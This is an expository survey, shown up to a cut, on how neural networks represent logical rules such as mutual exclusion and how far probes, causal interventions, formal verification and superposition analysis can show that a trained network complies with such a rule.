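# How neural networks represent logical constraints, and whether rule compliance can be verified in their weights

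## Logical constraints and what it means for a network to have one

A logical constraint is a rule about which combinations of facts may hold together. "Nothing is both a mammal and a reptile" and "every shark is a fish" are logical constraints. Conventional software often stores such rules as text, in a database or in source code, where a programmer can look them up. A neural network stores only numbers, which a training procedure adjusts over many examples, and the finished network often obeys rules that nobody wrote into it. Can anyone find such a rule in the numbers, and use them to show that the network will keep obeying it?

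Giunchiglia, Stoian and Lukasiewicz (2022), in *Deep Learning with Logical Constraints*, expect writing requirements to become a standard step in machine learning development, as it already is in software development, and stress that compliance is important in safety-critical uses. But checking whether a network has a rule first requires defining what that means. "The network has the rule" can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence for another.

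### Three kinds of constraint

In classical logic, every statement is either true or false. Two statements, A and B, therefore have four possible combinations of truth values, and a constraint on them amounts to a list of the combinations it permits.

| A | B | Not both | Exactly one | If A then B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | forbidden | forbidden | permitted |
| true | false | permitted | permitted | forbidden |
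| false | true | permitted | permitted | permitted |
| false | false | permitted | forbidden | permitted |

Mutual exclusion is the constraint "not both". One person cannot be in Paris and Tokyo at the same moment, but can be in neither. "Exactly one" is stronger because it also rules out neither. A coin lying flat on a table, for example, must show either heads or tails. Ordinary speech does not always distinguish the two constraints, but the difference matters when classifying animals. A frog is neither a mammal nor a reptile, so it satisfies "not both" but violates "exactly one".

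"Exactly one", the stronger rule, is also harder to satisfy by chance. Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*, write rules as true-or-false formulas over a language model's predictions and compute the share of truth-value combinations that satisfy each one. Three of the four rows above satisfy "not both", so a network that set A and B by tossing coins would comply three times in four, compared with one time in two for "exactly one". The negative base-2 logarithm of that share is the rule's information content, which is about 0.42 bits for "not both" and 1 bit for "exactly one". A fairly high rate of compliance with a weak rule is therefore poor evidence that a network has learned it.

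Consistency covers the relations that hold between statements because of what they mean. The simplest is negation, where exactly one of "the shop is open" and "the shop is not open" is true. Implication links a statement to its consequences, as in "if the shop is open, its door is unlocked". This rule is broken only when the shop is open and the door is locked, so a closed shop's door can be locked or unlocked. Paraphrases must be either both true or both false. For example, Richardson and colleagues say that "alcohol" should fit as the last word of "When driving, it is not safe to drink" if and only if it fits "It is not true that when driving it is safe to drink".

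A frame axiom is a statement that a given action leaves a given fact unchanged. For example, if the window was shut before and the action was boiling the kettle, the window is still shut afterwards. This is an ordinary implication, in which "the window was shut before" and "the window is shut afterwards" are separate statements. Frame axioms have their own name because any description of actions needs so many of them, nearly all too obvious for a person to mention.

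### Inside a neural network

A neural network consists of simple units, called neurons, joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that multiplies the value passing along it. A neuron sums its weighted inputs, adds a number of its own, called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function. In the oldest version, this is a step function. A neuron with inputs x₁, x₂, …, weights w₁, w₂, … and bias b outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b is zero or more, and 0 otherwise.

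A single neuron of this sort can compute simple logical functions. Suppose it has two inputs, each with weight 1. With a bias of −1, it fires when at least one input is 1, which is "or". With a bias of −2, it fires only when both are 1, which is "and". Perreault, Inoue and colleagues (2025) point out in *Neural Logic Networks for Interpretable Classification* that neural networks were originally justified, in 1943, by their ability to model networks of "and" and "or". Modern neurons output graded values instead of 0 and 1. A common type passes positive totals on unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

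A network's weights, which are usually taken to include its biases, stay fixed after training and are the same for every input. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input, so they change from one input to the next. A rule is supposed to hold for all inputs, so if a trained network contains one, it must be in the weights. Whether the animal in a given input is a mammal varies between inputs, so that information can only be in the activations.

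Most language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vector at each position then passes through all the layers, forming what is called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this stream and adds its own output to it, so the vector at any point is the sum of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. Attention layers contain several attention heads, which move information between positions. For each token, a head computes how much to draw from each earlier token and adds a blend of their information. Multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers are ordinary sets of neurons that work on each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score called a logit for every token in its vocabulary,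 and a standard formula converts these scores into probabilities. *What Do Large Language Models Know?* (Budding, 2025) follows the text "The Eiffel Tower is in" through such a model to its most probable continuation, "Paris".

Researchers use two main tools to look inside a network. One is the probe, a small classifier that they train on the network's activations. They run the network on, say, a thousand descriptions of animals, record the activations at some layer, and train the probe to tell from those activations alone which animals are mammals. The probe is usually linear, meaning that it computes a single weighted sum of the activations and compares it with a threshold. If it succeeds on animals left out of its training, that layer contains information about whether an animal is a mammal, in a form that is easy to extract.

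A causal intervention goes further by changing or removing an activation partway through a run and checking whether the output changes as predicted. One common version, activation patching, replaces an activation with its value from a different input. Suppose a researcher takes an activation from a run on a sentence about the Colosseum and pastes it into a run on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation carried information about the location that later layers use.

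### Four claims about one rule

The weakest claim about a network and a rule such as "never both A and B" is that the network *complies*, meaning that its outputs satisfy the rule on a stated set of inputs. The claim must include the set because running tests one by one can show compliance on ten thousand test questions, but not on every possible question. The output format alone can also guarantee compliance. A language model that must fill one blank with one word will never fill it with both "mammal" and "reptile", whatever its weights.

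A network *encodes* the rule if the states it settles into are the situations the rule permits, under a stated mapping from its states to truth values. This is a claim about the whole range of the network's behaviour.

A network *represents the facts* that the rule governs if its activations carry information about whether A holds and whether B holds. It *uses* that representation if the information affects its output, which a causal intervention can test.

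*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, separates four properties of an internal state: it carries information, the information is useful for some goal, its format is usable, and the system actually uses it. A state can carry information and lack any of the other three. The signals leaving the retina contain everything needed to identify an object, but the brain must process them further before the identity becomes easy to read. A state might also hold relevant information in a readable format and have no effect downstream. A linear probe shows that a state carries information and, assuming that linear means readable, that the format is usable, but it doesn't show that the system uses the information. *Representation in large language models* (2025) makes the same distinction between what a successful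 probe shows and what is shown by an intervention that degrades or changes the relevant behaviour.

Philosophers often reserve the word "representation" for states that pass both tests and one more. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, adopt three criteria from earlier work by Harding: the state bears information about a property, the system uses that information for its task, and the state can misrepresent the property, for example by taking the value for "mammal" when the animal is a lizard. On this stricter usage, a network uses whatever it represents. The looser usage is more useful for sorting evidence, because probes and interventions give different results, and using one word for both hides which of them a researcher has.

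### Three networks that obey the same rule

Three hypothetical networks each receive a description of an animal and have two output neurons, A for "mammal" and B for "reptile". None of them has ever switched on both neurons in testing.

The silent network never switches on either output, because its output neurons have biases so negative that no input can overcome them. It complies with "not both" on every input, and this can be proved in one line. "Not both" permits three situations (mammal only, reptile only, neither), but the network only produces "neither", so it encodes the stronger rule "nothing is a mammal and nothing is a reptile". Its lower layers might still come from an excellent animal classifier. In that case a probe would find mammals and reptiles separated in the activations, but no intervention on those activations would change an output.

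The table network has memorised a list. It has one hidden neuron for each animal in its training data, which fires when a description closely matches that animal and switches on the stored answer. The network complies on the list because no stored answer contains both A and B, but it is not guaranteed to comply for other animals. A pangolin, for example, has hair, milk and scales. If its description is close enough to the entries for both the anteater and the lizard, both hidden neurons fire, and so do both outputs.

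A linear probe can learn to read *any* property of the listed animals from the table network, even whether the English name starts with a vowel. Each listed animal has its own neuron, so the probe can give each neuron whatever weight the label requires. Only a test on animals missing from the list would expose this, which is why some are held back.

The suppressor network contains a mechanism that prevents its two outputs, A and B, from firing together. Suppose that it has two input neurons, one that is 1 when the description shows signs of a mammal (hair, milk) and one that is 1 when it shows signs of a reptile (scales). Every other unit fires when its total is at least 0. Output A and a hidden unit, s, each read the mammal input with weight 1 and bias −1, so both copy it. Output B reads the reptile input with weight 1 and s with weight −1, and its bias is −1. For a lizard, B's total is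 1 − 0 − 1 = 0, so it fires. For a pangolin, which has both hair and scales, B's total is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so B stays off while A fires. For a frog, which shows signs of neither, both outputs stay off.

Holding s at 0 and showing the network the pangolin again raises B's total to 0, and the network outputs both "mammal" and "reptile". The same change breaks the rule for every animal with signs of both, whether or not it is on the list. The table network has no comparable place to intervene. Silencing its hidden neuron for the iguana removes the answer for the iguana and leaves every other animal's answer unchanged. Budding uses this contrast, which goes back to the philosopher Martin Davies, to separate a network that only conforms to a pattern from one with a "causal common factor" behind all the cases that show it. Interventions can distinguish the two even when they behave identically on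 the listed animals. The unit s also passes the test of misrepresentation, because forcing it to 1 for a lizard removes the lizard's correct label, as if the network had detected a mammal.

The suppressor is small enough to show what a proof of compliance involves. A specification is a rule about inputs and outputs, written precisely enough for a program to check. For the suppressor, the specification is that outputs A and B are never both 1 when each of the two input neurons is set to 0 or 1. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a specification holds for every input in a stated set. The suppressor has only four possible inputs, so they can all be tried. Trying every input becomes infeasible even for fairly small networks, since three hundred such inputs have more possible settings than the observable universe has atoms.

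The same conclusion can be proved another way. If A fires, the mammal signs are present, so s is 1. B's total is then at most 1 − 1 − 1 = −1, so B cannot fire. This proof relies on a mechanistic explanation, an account of the algorithm that the weights carry out step by step, and the proof's length does not depend on the number of inputs. Neither proof shows whether the input neurons describe real animals correctly. If a snake is described as hairy, the network classifies it as a mammal and still complies with the rule.

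### A formal definition of encoding

The claim that a network encodes a rule has been the vaguest of the four. Researchers who combine neural networks with symbolic logic used several notions of encoding, each tied to its own method, until *A semantic framework for neurosymbolic computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2025) proposed one definition to cover most of them.

The definition starts with the network's state, which is the list of all its neurons' values at one moment. The network updates its state repeatedly, and in the simplest case it settles into a single final state. Some networks cycle among several states instead, and every state in the cycle then counts as final. An encoding function maps each final state to the situation, or set of situations, that it represents. An aggregation function, usually the union, combines the results into M(N), the set of situations at which the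 network N arrives. M(L) is the set of situations that the rules L permit.

The network is a *neural model* of L if M(N) is not empty and is a subset of M(L). It is a *semantic encoding* of L if, in addition, the statements that hold throughout M(N) are exactly those that follow from L. The easiest way to meet the second condition is for M(N) to equal M(L).

The silent network shows why the second condition is needed. With its two outputs read in the obvious way, it is a neural model of "not both", since "neither" is a permitted situation. It is not a semantic encoding, because "A is false" is true of every state it reaches but does not follow from "not both". If the table network is restricted to its list, and the list includes a mammal, a reptile and a frog, it reaches all three permitted situations and no others. It is therefore a semantic encoding of the rule, just as the suppressor is.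 Semantic encoding constrains only the states in which a network ends up, so any requirement about the mechanism that produces them must be stated separately.

Odense and d'Avila Garcez illustrate the idea with a network of four neurons for three rules: C if A; C if B; A. The last rule is a fact with no condition. Three of the neurons represent the statements A, B and C, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Neurons A and B each connect to a hidden neuron h, which connects to C, and all three connections have weight 1. A has bias 1, and B, h and C have bias −1. All neurons use the step function and update at the same time, each from the old values of the others.

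Start in the state (A, B, h, C) = (0, 1, 0, 1), which asserts B and C and denies A.

- Neuron A has no inputs, and its total is its bias, 1, so it becomes 1. B's total is −1, so it becomes 0. The total at h is 0 + 1 − 1 = 0, so h becomes 1. C reads the old h, which was 0, and its total of −1 makes it 0. The new state is (1, 0, 1, 0).
- On the next update A and B stay as they are, h gets 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 and stays at 1, and C now reads an h of 1, gets 1 − 1 = 0 and becomes 1. The state is (1, 0, 1, 1).
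- A further update changes nothing. The network has settled with A true, B false and C true.

The network reaches the state (1, 0, 1, 1) within three updates from any of its sixteen possible states. After one update, A is 1 and B is 0; after two, h is 1; after three, C is 1. This process is recognisable as inference, because two updates have the same effect on A, B and C as one round of applying the rules. In each round, a statement becomes true if it is a given fact or if a rule derives it from statements that were true before, and becomes false otherwise.

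B ends up false, although no rule states this. The example comes from logic programming, where by convention a statement counts as false if no rule derives it. Under this convention, the three rules have a single model, which the network finds, so the network is a semantic encoding of them. In ordinary logic, the same rules permit two situations, because B could also be true without violating any of them. The network would then be only a neural model of the rules, because it makes B false while the rules leave B open. The weights are the same in both cases, so whether the network semantically encodes the rules depends on how the rules are interpreted.

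### What the analyst chooses

The claim that a network encodes a set of rules also depends on the encoding function, which we cannot determine from the network alone. The four-neuron network encodes the rules under its original labels. If we swap two labels, so that the neuron that settles at 0 stands for C and the output neuron stands for B, the stable state represents A and B as true and C as false. This violates "C if A", although the weights are unchanged.

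Odense and d'Avila Garcez deliberately leave open which mappings are permitted, and they compare three levels of freedom. The strictest maps each statement to one neuron. A looser family maps each statement to a pattern of neurons. The loosest allows any assignment of situations to states, which makes the definition empty, because a network with a single stable state then "encodes" any set of rules if that state is mapped to all the situations the rules permit. They liken this to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that, under a sufficiently liberal mapping, every physical system implements every automaton. To avoid the problem, they require the mapping to preserve some structure, but they decline to say in general which structure, because it depends on the logic and the network.

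This hardly matters for the hand-built example, since whoever set the weights also chose the labels, but a network that has learned from data has no labels. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) compares a network whose weights were set by hand to carry out an algorithm with one trained on the same task, and finds that inspecting the trained weights gives no insight into whether that network uses the algorithm. Even labels that engineers supply may no longer apply after training. Perreault and colleagues describe an early system whose designers wrote rules into the starting weights but could not extract them after training, because the rules had become spread over many neurons.

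Causal interventions do not settle how a network maps onto an algorithm if the mapping may be arbitrarily complicated. The evidence that a network carries out an algorithm is that interventions on the network have the effects the algorithm predicts. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, with no limit on the mapping's complexity and under fairly weak assumptions, *any* network matches *any* algorithm. The paper also reports experiments on language models with random weights, which could not do the task at all: working out which of two people named in a sentence is the indirect object. With a flexible enough mapping, interventions on these untrained models still agreed with the algorithm's predictions 100% of the time.

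A powerful mapping can supply all of the algorithm's complexity itself, so researchers commonly allow only linear mappings, which amounts to allowing a rotation of the coordinates used to describe a layer's activations. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. No grouping of individual neurons matched the obvious three-step algorithm, but the algorithm's intermediate steps appeared after a rotation. This is a much stronger finding than a match under an unrestricted mapping, because a rotation can add little that the network lacks. However, linearity is still an assumption about how networks store information, and it fails for some small recurrent networks.

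Geiger and colleagues accept the triviality result, and the conclusion they draw from it seems right. A mapping that reproduces a network's behaviour on the inputs used to find it gives real control over the network on those inputs, but it explains something only if it also predicts what the network will do on new inputs. Consistent with this, Sutter and colleagues report that the mapping needed for a perfect match became simpler as their language models trained. Anyone claiming that a trained network encodes "never both A and B" should therefore specify which mapping they used, whether they fixed it before or after looking at the results, and what they tested it on.

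### The rule and the facts it applies to

Suppose we have a good mapping. One probe detects "mammal" in the activations and another detects "reptile", both work on new animals, and interventions confirm that the network's outputs depend on the features they detect. This shows that the network represents and uses the facts the rule governs, but not that it represents the rule that no animal is both a mammal and a reptile. The evidence so far doesn't exclude the possibility that both probes would respond to a pangolin at once.

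In the suppressor network, the activation of s represents whether the current animal has the signs of a mammal. The rule "not both" is in the weight of −1 from s to B, which is the same for every animal, and no activation represents it. Setting that weight to 0 would remove the rule but keep all the network's information about animals.

Following Davies, Budding distinguishes three grades of relation between a system and a rule, which bear on whether that weight represents the rule. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it stores the rule as a statement and uses that statement. It merely conforms to the rule if its outputs happen to fit. Between these is tacit knowledge, where the system stores no such statement but has a structure that corresponds to the rule and causes the behaviour the rule describes. Budding acknowledges the dispute over whether this middle grade should be called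 "knowledge" but sets it aside. The grade is useful, and the suppressor clearly belongs in it, because one can identify the part that causes the behaviour and predict what happens without it.

Much of the evidence about trained networks concerns facts rather than rules. Probes recover the position of the pieces from a network trained on moves of the board game Othello, or the truth of a sentence from a language model, and interventions then show whether the network uses this information. These results do not by themselves show that the network represents a rule. For example, an Othello probe that must label each square black, white or empty will give every square exactly one label, even if its input is random numbers, because the constraint is built into the probe.

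## Why trained networks rarely contain rules as separate statements

The suppressor network has a single weight that implements its rule because its designer put it there. The weights of a trained network aren't chosen individually, and there are five reasons to doubt that training will leave a rule in a single identifiable place, concerning the training objective, the output layer, the data, the weights and the activations. There is a serious objection to each, and even together they make such a rule unlikely, but not impossible. A later section on networks trained on Sudoku includes a counterexample.

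### What next-token training rewards

A language model learns by predicting each token of its training text from the tokens before it. The cross-entropy loss for each prediction is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the weights to lower the total loss. Suppose the training text includes the sentences "A golden retriever is a dog" and "A golden retriever is a mammal". The total loss has one term for "dog" in the first sentence and another for "mammal" in the second, but no term for the relation between the two sentences.

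Richardson and colleagues' ModelLog framework writes rules as formulas over a model's predictions. Each observed token gets a variable that is true if the model accepts that token in that position. The formula for a text of n tokens is a conjunction stating that all n variables are true, with no "if" or "not both" conditions. If each variable's probability is the model's next-token probability, the probability of the conjunction is the product of those probabilities. That product is the likelihood of the text, and its negative logarithm is the cross-entropy loss.

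Richardson and colleagues argue that text doesn't need to state rules because it supplies their instances, which are stricter than the rules. A conjunction of n variables permits exactly one of their 2ⁿ combinations, so it carries n bits of information, the most that any satisfiable formula over those variables can carry. The rule "if golden retrievers are dogs and dogs are mammals, then golden retrievers are mammals" links three predictions but forbids only one of their eight combinations, so it carries about 0.19 bits. A model that predicts all three sentences satisfies the rule automatically.

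A conjunction of instances works for the instances the text contains. If a corpus mentions that the aardwolf is a hyena but never that it is a mammal, the conjunction doesn't settle whether it is a mammal.

Richardson and colleagues also suggest that informativeness strengthens the training signal, because the gradient of the loss includes a factor of 2 to the power of the number of bits. That factor cancels with another in the same product, the formula's probability of being satisfied by chance, which is 2 to the *minus* that power. The remaining multiplier is one divided by the formula's current probability under the model. A long conjunction therefore produces a strong signal because it is improbable, and any other formula with the same probability would get the same multiplier. Richardson and colleagues call their answer partial and have not trained models on such losses at scale. The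 pretrained models they tested often broke rules of this kind.

### Competition within one prompt

The softmax formula turns logits into probabilities. For logits z₁, z₂, …, the probability of token i is exp(zᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(zⱼ) over all tokens j. The probabilities add up to 1, so a model that gives "reptile" a probability of 0.9 after "A gecko is a" can give "mammal" at most 0.1.

This only resembles mutual exclusion, because continuations compete for probability regardless of their meaning. "Lizard" would also be a true continuation, and it loses probability to "reptile" just as "mammal" does. A low probability can mean that a continuation is false or that it has many plausible alternatives. Richardson and colleagues give the example of a small model, SmolLM2-135M, completing "A computer is not an". "Airplane" is a good answer, but the model gave it a probability of 0.0055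 because it spread its probability over the equivalent of about 53 plausible continuations.

The model applies softmax separately for each prompt, so softmax cannot keep answers to different prompts consistent. For example, the model can give "yes" a probability of 0.9 for both "Is a gecko a reptile?" and "Is a gecko a mammal?" The two runs use the same weights and may compute much the same information about geckos, which can keep the answers consistent, but in that case the model has learned the connection in its lower layers.

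Softmax also never gives a token a probability of exactly zero, since exp(z) is positive for every finite z. A token whose logit is 20 below the highest has a probability of at most about two in a billion. A forbidden token with a one-in-a-million chance at each draw has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in a million independent draws.

In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to produce balanced brackets. In such strings, "]" can never come directly after "{". Minimizing cross-entropy loss requires giving "]" a probability of zero there, which takes infinite weights, so they used squared error in their theorems instead.

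We can't infer much from this about what the weights contain. A network could match brackets perfectly in its inner layers and still give the wrong bracket a small probability at the output. Always choosing the highest-scoring token would keep that probability from affecting the generated text, and software can remove it by setting forbidden logits to minus infinity. The softmax premise rules out a guarantee only for unrestricted sampling.

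### Many functions fit the same data

Suppose ten yes-or-no questions describe an animal, giving 1,024 possible descriptions. The training data cover 1,000 of them and never label an animal both mammal and reptile. For each of the remaining 24, a function can output mammal, reptile, both or neither, so 4²⁴ functions, about 280 trillion, fit the training data perfectly. Only 3²⁴ of them, about one in a thousand, never output "both". If training picked at random among the functions that fit, a perfect fit to data that obey a rule would therefore be very weak evidence that the network follows the rule on other descriptions.

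Training seems to favour functions that are simple for the network in question. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) investigates a conjecture of this sort. RASP is a family of small programming languages whose operations mirror those of a transformer. The conjecture is that if a task has a short RASP program, a transformer trained on short inputs will also handle longer ones. Huang and colleagues trained small transformers on formal tasks and tried to translate each one back into a program. They often recovered short, readable programs, including one that counts brackets, from the networks that handled longer inputs, but none from the networks that failed on them.

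Simplicity can also favour a network that breaks the rule. A network with two independent detectors, where hair switches on "mammal" and scales switch on "reptile", is simpler than the suppressor, which needs an extra unit and an extra connection. If no animal in the training data has both hair and scales, the two networks fit the data equally well, and a preference for simplicity selects the one that classifies a pangolin as both a mammal and a reptile.

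Wen and colleagues trained networks on strings of fewer than 28 brackets. The networks predicted the closing bracket correctly at least 97% of the time on new strings of the same kind, but their accuracy was far from optimal on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. They had learned something that agrees with the bracket-matching rule on short strings but not on long ones.

### Many weight settings compute the same function

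Even if training always found the right function, the weights could differ between runs. The neurons in a hidden layer of 50 can be arranged in about 3 × 10⁶⁴ orders without changing the network's outputs. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which replace negative totals with zero. Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias while halving its outgoing weights also leaves the outputs unchanged. These differences are harmless because reordering or rescaling the neurons undoes them. Weights are hard to read because networks with the same behaviour can also work in different ways.

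Wen and colleagues chose brackets because the textbook algorithm for matching them is well known. Balanced strings of several bracket types form a Dyck language, which includes "[()]" but not "([)]". In the bounded version, brackets nest only to a fixed depth. A conventional program adds each opening bracket to the top of a stack and removes it when its matching closing bracket arrives, so the top bracket always determines which closing bracket may come next. Earlier researchers had found attention heads that seemed to do the same, drawing mainly on the last unmatched opening bracket.

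Wen and colleagues proved that a transformer does not need such a pattern. Their main theorem concerns two-layer transformers whose first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. Under mild conditions, such a network can predict optimally at every length only if the second attention layer's contributions from an opening bracket and its matching closing bracket cancel out. This *balance condition* is also sufficient for a suitable construction.

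The proof that the contributions of matched pairs must cancel inserts more and more of these pairs into a valid beginning of a string. The pairs do not affect which bracket must close next. If their contributions did not cancel, they would add up with each insertion and dominate the total after the network rescales it to a fixed length. In the limit, the output would no longer depend on the last unmatched bracket, so the network could not predict the right closing bracket. For networks that are only nearly optimal on strings of length N, a second theorem allows each pair to leave a residue, which must shrink in proportion to 1/N relative to the contribution of the brackets that determine the prediction.

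The balance condition barely constrains where attention goes. It can hold even when a head attends equally to every earlier position, the least informative pattern possible. In the string "([][", the first "[" and the "]" cancel, leaving only the contributions of the "(" at depth 1 and the last "[" at depth 2. The later MLP layers can identify the deeper one and predict "]". Wen and colleagues fixed attention to be uniform and still got more than 99% accuracy.

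The result about single weight matrices relies on pruning, which means setting some weights to zero. For any target transformer, a much larger transformer with random weights and four times the depth can, with high probability, be pruned to closely approximate the target. For any one weight matrix in the random network and any two targets that behave differently, there are prunings that approximate each target and leave identical numbers in that matrix. Someone who inspected only that matrix could not tell which of the two targets the pruned network approximates.

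Wen and colleagues also ran experiments to test whether training finds the strange solutions that the proofs show are possible. They trained two-layer networks with one attention head from 40 random starting points on two types of bracket nested up to four deep. Most of the attention patterns did not look like a stack, and they differed greatly between runs. On a test string, the average squared difference between two networks' patterns was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it, compared with 2.85 for purely random patterns. With a fixed first layer of the kind in the theorem, the difference fell to 0.24 for one way of encoding the brackets, so the variety depends on how much freedom the architecture allows. Adding a training term that penalised any change in the output when matched brackets were inserted made the networks more balanced and improved their accuracy on long strings.

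The criticism is aimed at "myopic" interpretation, which looks at one component at a time. Huang and colleagues can be read as replying to it, because they translate the whole network. They first rewrite it exactly as a RASP-like program, with one variable for each path that information can take through the layers. This program grows exponentially with depth, so they remove every part that hardly affects the output and replace learned matrices with simple standard operations where they can. They accept the result if it matches the network's answers at every position that counts on at least 90% of inputs. The two studies are compatible, because Wen's ordinary networks generalised poorly to long strings, and Huang's translation fails on networks like that. When a network has learned the general algorithm, the algorithm may be recoverable even though no single matrix displays it. This evidence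 comes from small models on formal tasks, and the exact rewriting assumes that one of the transformer's rescaling steps is linear.

*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) reports a group of components that recognises nested brackets in a transformer trained on natural language. Training on natural language is closer to real use, but it is unclear whether the components follow the textbook algorithm for matching brackets.

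Examining the whole network does not guarantee a unique answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each on "exactly one". The network was small enough for them to list every subnetwork, and they found 85 that reproduce the behaviour perfectly by themselves. Each of these had on average 536 consistent readings as a set of logic gates. When they instead started from two candidate algorithms and tried to map them onto the network, they found 159 mappings that passed every interventional test. Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of subnetwork readings from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates.

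Méloux and colleagues consider the objection that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation predicts the network's behaviour and allows people to control it. This objection seems largely right for checking compliance, because a proof needs only one correct account of the weights, even if others exist. The danger, as with overly flexible mappings, is that an account fits only the inputs someone tried. With two binary inputs, there are only four settings on which an account could fail.

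### Features that share directions

The last reason is that the facts a network stores can overlap. Interpretability researchers often treat activations as sums of *features*, one of which might be "mentions a dog". Each feature has its own direction in the space of activations and a strength that varies with the input. A space of 100 dimensions has room for only 100 directions at right angles to each other, but a network can represent more than 100 features if their directions overlap. This is called superposition. It causes interference, because reading one feature also picks up some of any other feature with an overlapping direction.

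*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in very small networks that compress a list of features into fewer dimensions and then reconstruct it through ReLUs. When features were often active together, a network with five features and two dimensions kept the two most important features and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, the network kept four, arranged as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. In another experiment, the features came in pairs whose members were never active together. The trained networks placed the members of each pair in opposite directions, the natural arrangement for two facts that exclude each other.

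A hand-built network with two inputs and two outputs shows what this does to a rule. Let x₁ and x₂ be numbers between 0 and 1, and let the outputs be

y₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

y₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)

The *opposed-pair network* has two rows of weights, (1, −1) for the first output and (−1, 1) for the second. The totals entering the two ReLUs are always opposite numbers, so the outputs are never both positive. The last column of the table shows the second output after a small change to its weights.

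| x₁ | x₂ | y₁ | y₂ | y₂ with weights (−0.9, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.72 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |

In the bottom row, the altered network has two positive outputs and breaks the rule. Its first row of weights is still (1, −1), so that row alone did not contain the rule. Neither did the second row, since a change to the first could break the rule in the same way. The opposed-pair network complies because of a relation between the rows, in which one is a negative multiple of the other. It has no counterpart to the suppressor's mammal-detecting unit, but interventions would still be informative, because setting either of its negative weights to zero breaks the rule. The bracket networks that satisfy the balance condition have their rule in a similar form, as an opposition between two contributions.

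The network follows the rule but gives a wrong answer when both inputs are 1. Both outputs are then 0, which indicates "neither" instead of "both". *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same arrangement as a way to store two independent features in one number, h = x₁ − x₂, where each feature is either 0 (inactive) or 1 (active). Reading them back with ReLUs fails only when both are active. If each is active on 1% of inputs, this readout captures about 99% of each feature's variance, while the best linear readout captures 50% however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score badly on a feature that the next layer recovers almost perfectly.

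If two features are never active at the same time, they can overlap without interfering with each other. Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, argue that mutual exclusion, more than rarity, makes superposition possible. They trained a toy network on two groups of 20 features, with at most one active per group, and gave it 12 dimensions. Features in the same group overlapped, while the two groups occupied separate five-dimensional subspaces at right angles to each other.

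Huang and Hahn then looked for similar subspaces in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. They replaced the activations in one subspace at a time to change a single piece of information, such as which token came before. They scored how concentrated the effect was, from 0 (spread evenly over the subspaces) to 1 (confined to one). Their method averaged 0.71, compared with 0.56 for the best alternative and 0.21 for a random division. Such a subspace works like a variable that can be "Alice" or "Bob", but it doesn't make the two values mutually exclusive, because nothing prevents an earlier layer from writing the sum of both vectors into it.

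More recent work makes it look doubtful that geometry reveals the rules directly, with opposite directions marking facts that exclude each other. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained similar networks on data recording which of 10,000 common words occur in passages of Wikipedia, and found that overlap between directions can be useful instead of harmful. "December" and "Christmas" have overlapping directions because they occur together, so each helps to reconstruct the other. The arrangement also depends on the number of dimensions. Given the same data on 12 artificial features whose correlations form a circle, the network arranged the features in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in opposite pairs when it had between six and ten.

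*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons why features share dimensions. Some share them because they are related. In the paper's illustration, "heads" and "tails" point in opposite directions along one line, and "rock", "paper" and "scissors" form a triangle in a plane at right angles to that line. Extracting the five vectors separately loses this structure, but Ivanov and colleagues recover it from a matrix that combines all the vectors. Other features, such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra", share dimensions only because they rarely occur in the same text.

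Opposite directions alone may not show whether a rule prevents two features from occurring together. For instance, Elhage and colleagues found opposite pairs at 80% sparsity among features that varied independently. Unlike the two sides of a coin, such features can occur together. If a network stores marine biology and abstract algebra as an opposed pair, it will tend to miss both subjects in a text that discusses both.

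## Exclusive and contradictory facts in language models' answers

Asking a language model questions is easier than interpreting its geometry, and the answers can show directly whether it breaks a rule. To test the rule "nothing is both a plant and a vertebrate", a tester asks in separate sessions whether a pine is a plant and whether a pine is a vertebrate. Two "yes" answers count as a violation. The tester needs no access to the weights and only has to know which combinations of answers the rule forbids, not which answers are correct. The sessions should be separate so that the model can't adjust its second answer to fit the first.

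### Counting broken rules

In *BeliefBank*, Kassner, Tafjord and colleagues (2021) ran an early test of this kind on Macaw, a question-answering model. They asked it yes-or-no questions about animals and plants and checked the answers against 2,612 rules. Most were implications, such as "if X is a dog, then X has a tail". The rest expressed 388 mutual exclusions, each as a pair of implications, such as "if X is a bird, then X is not a fish" and "if X is a fish, then X is not a bird".

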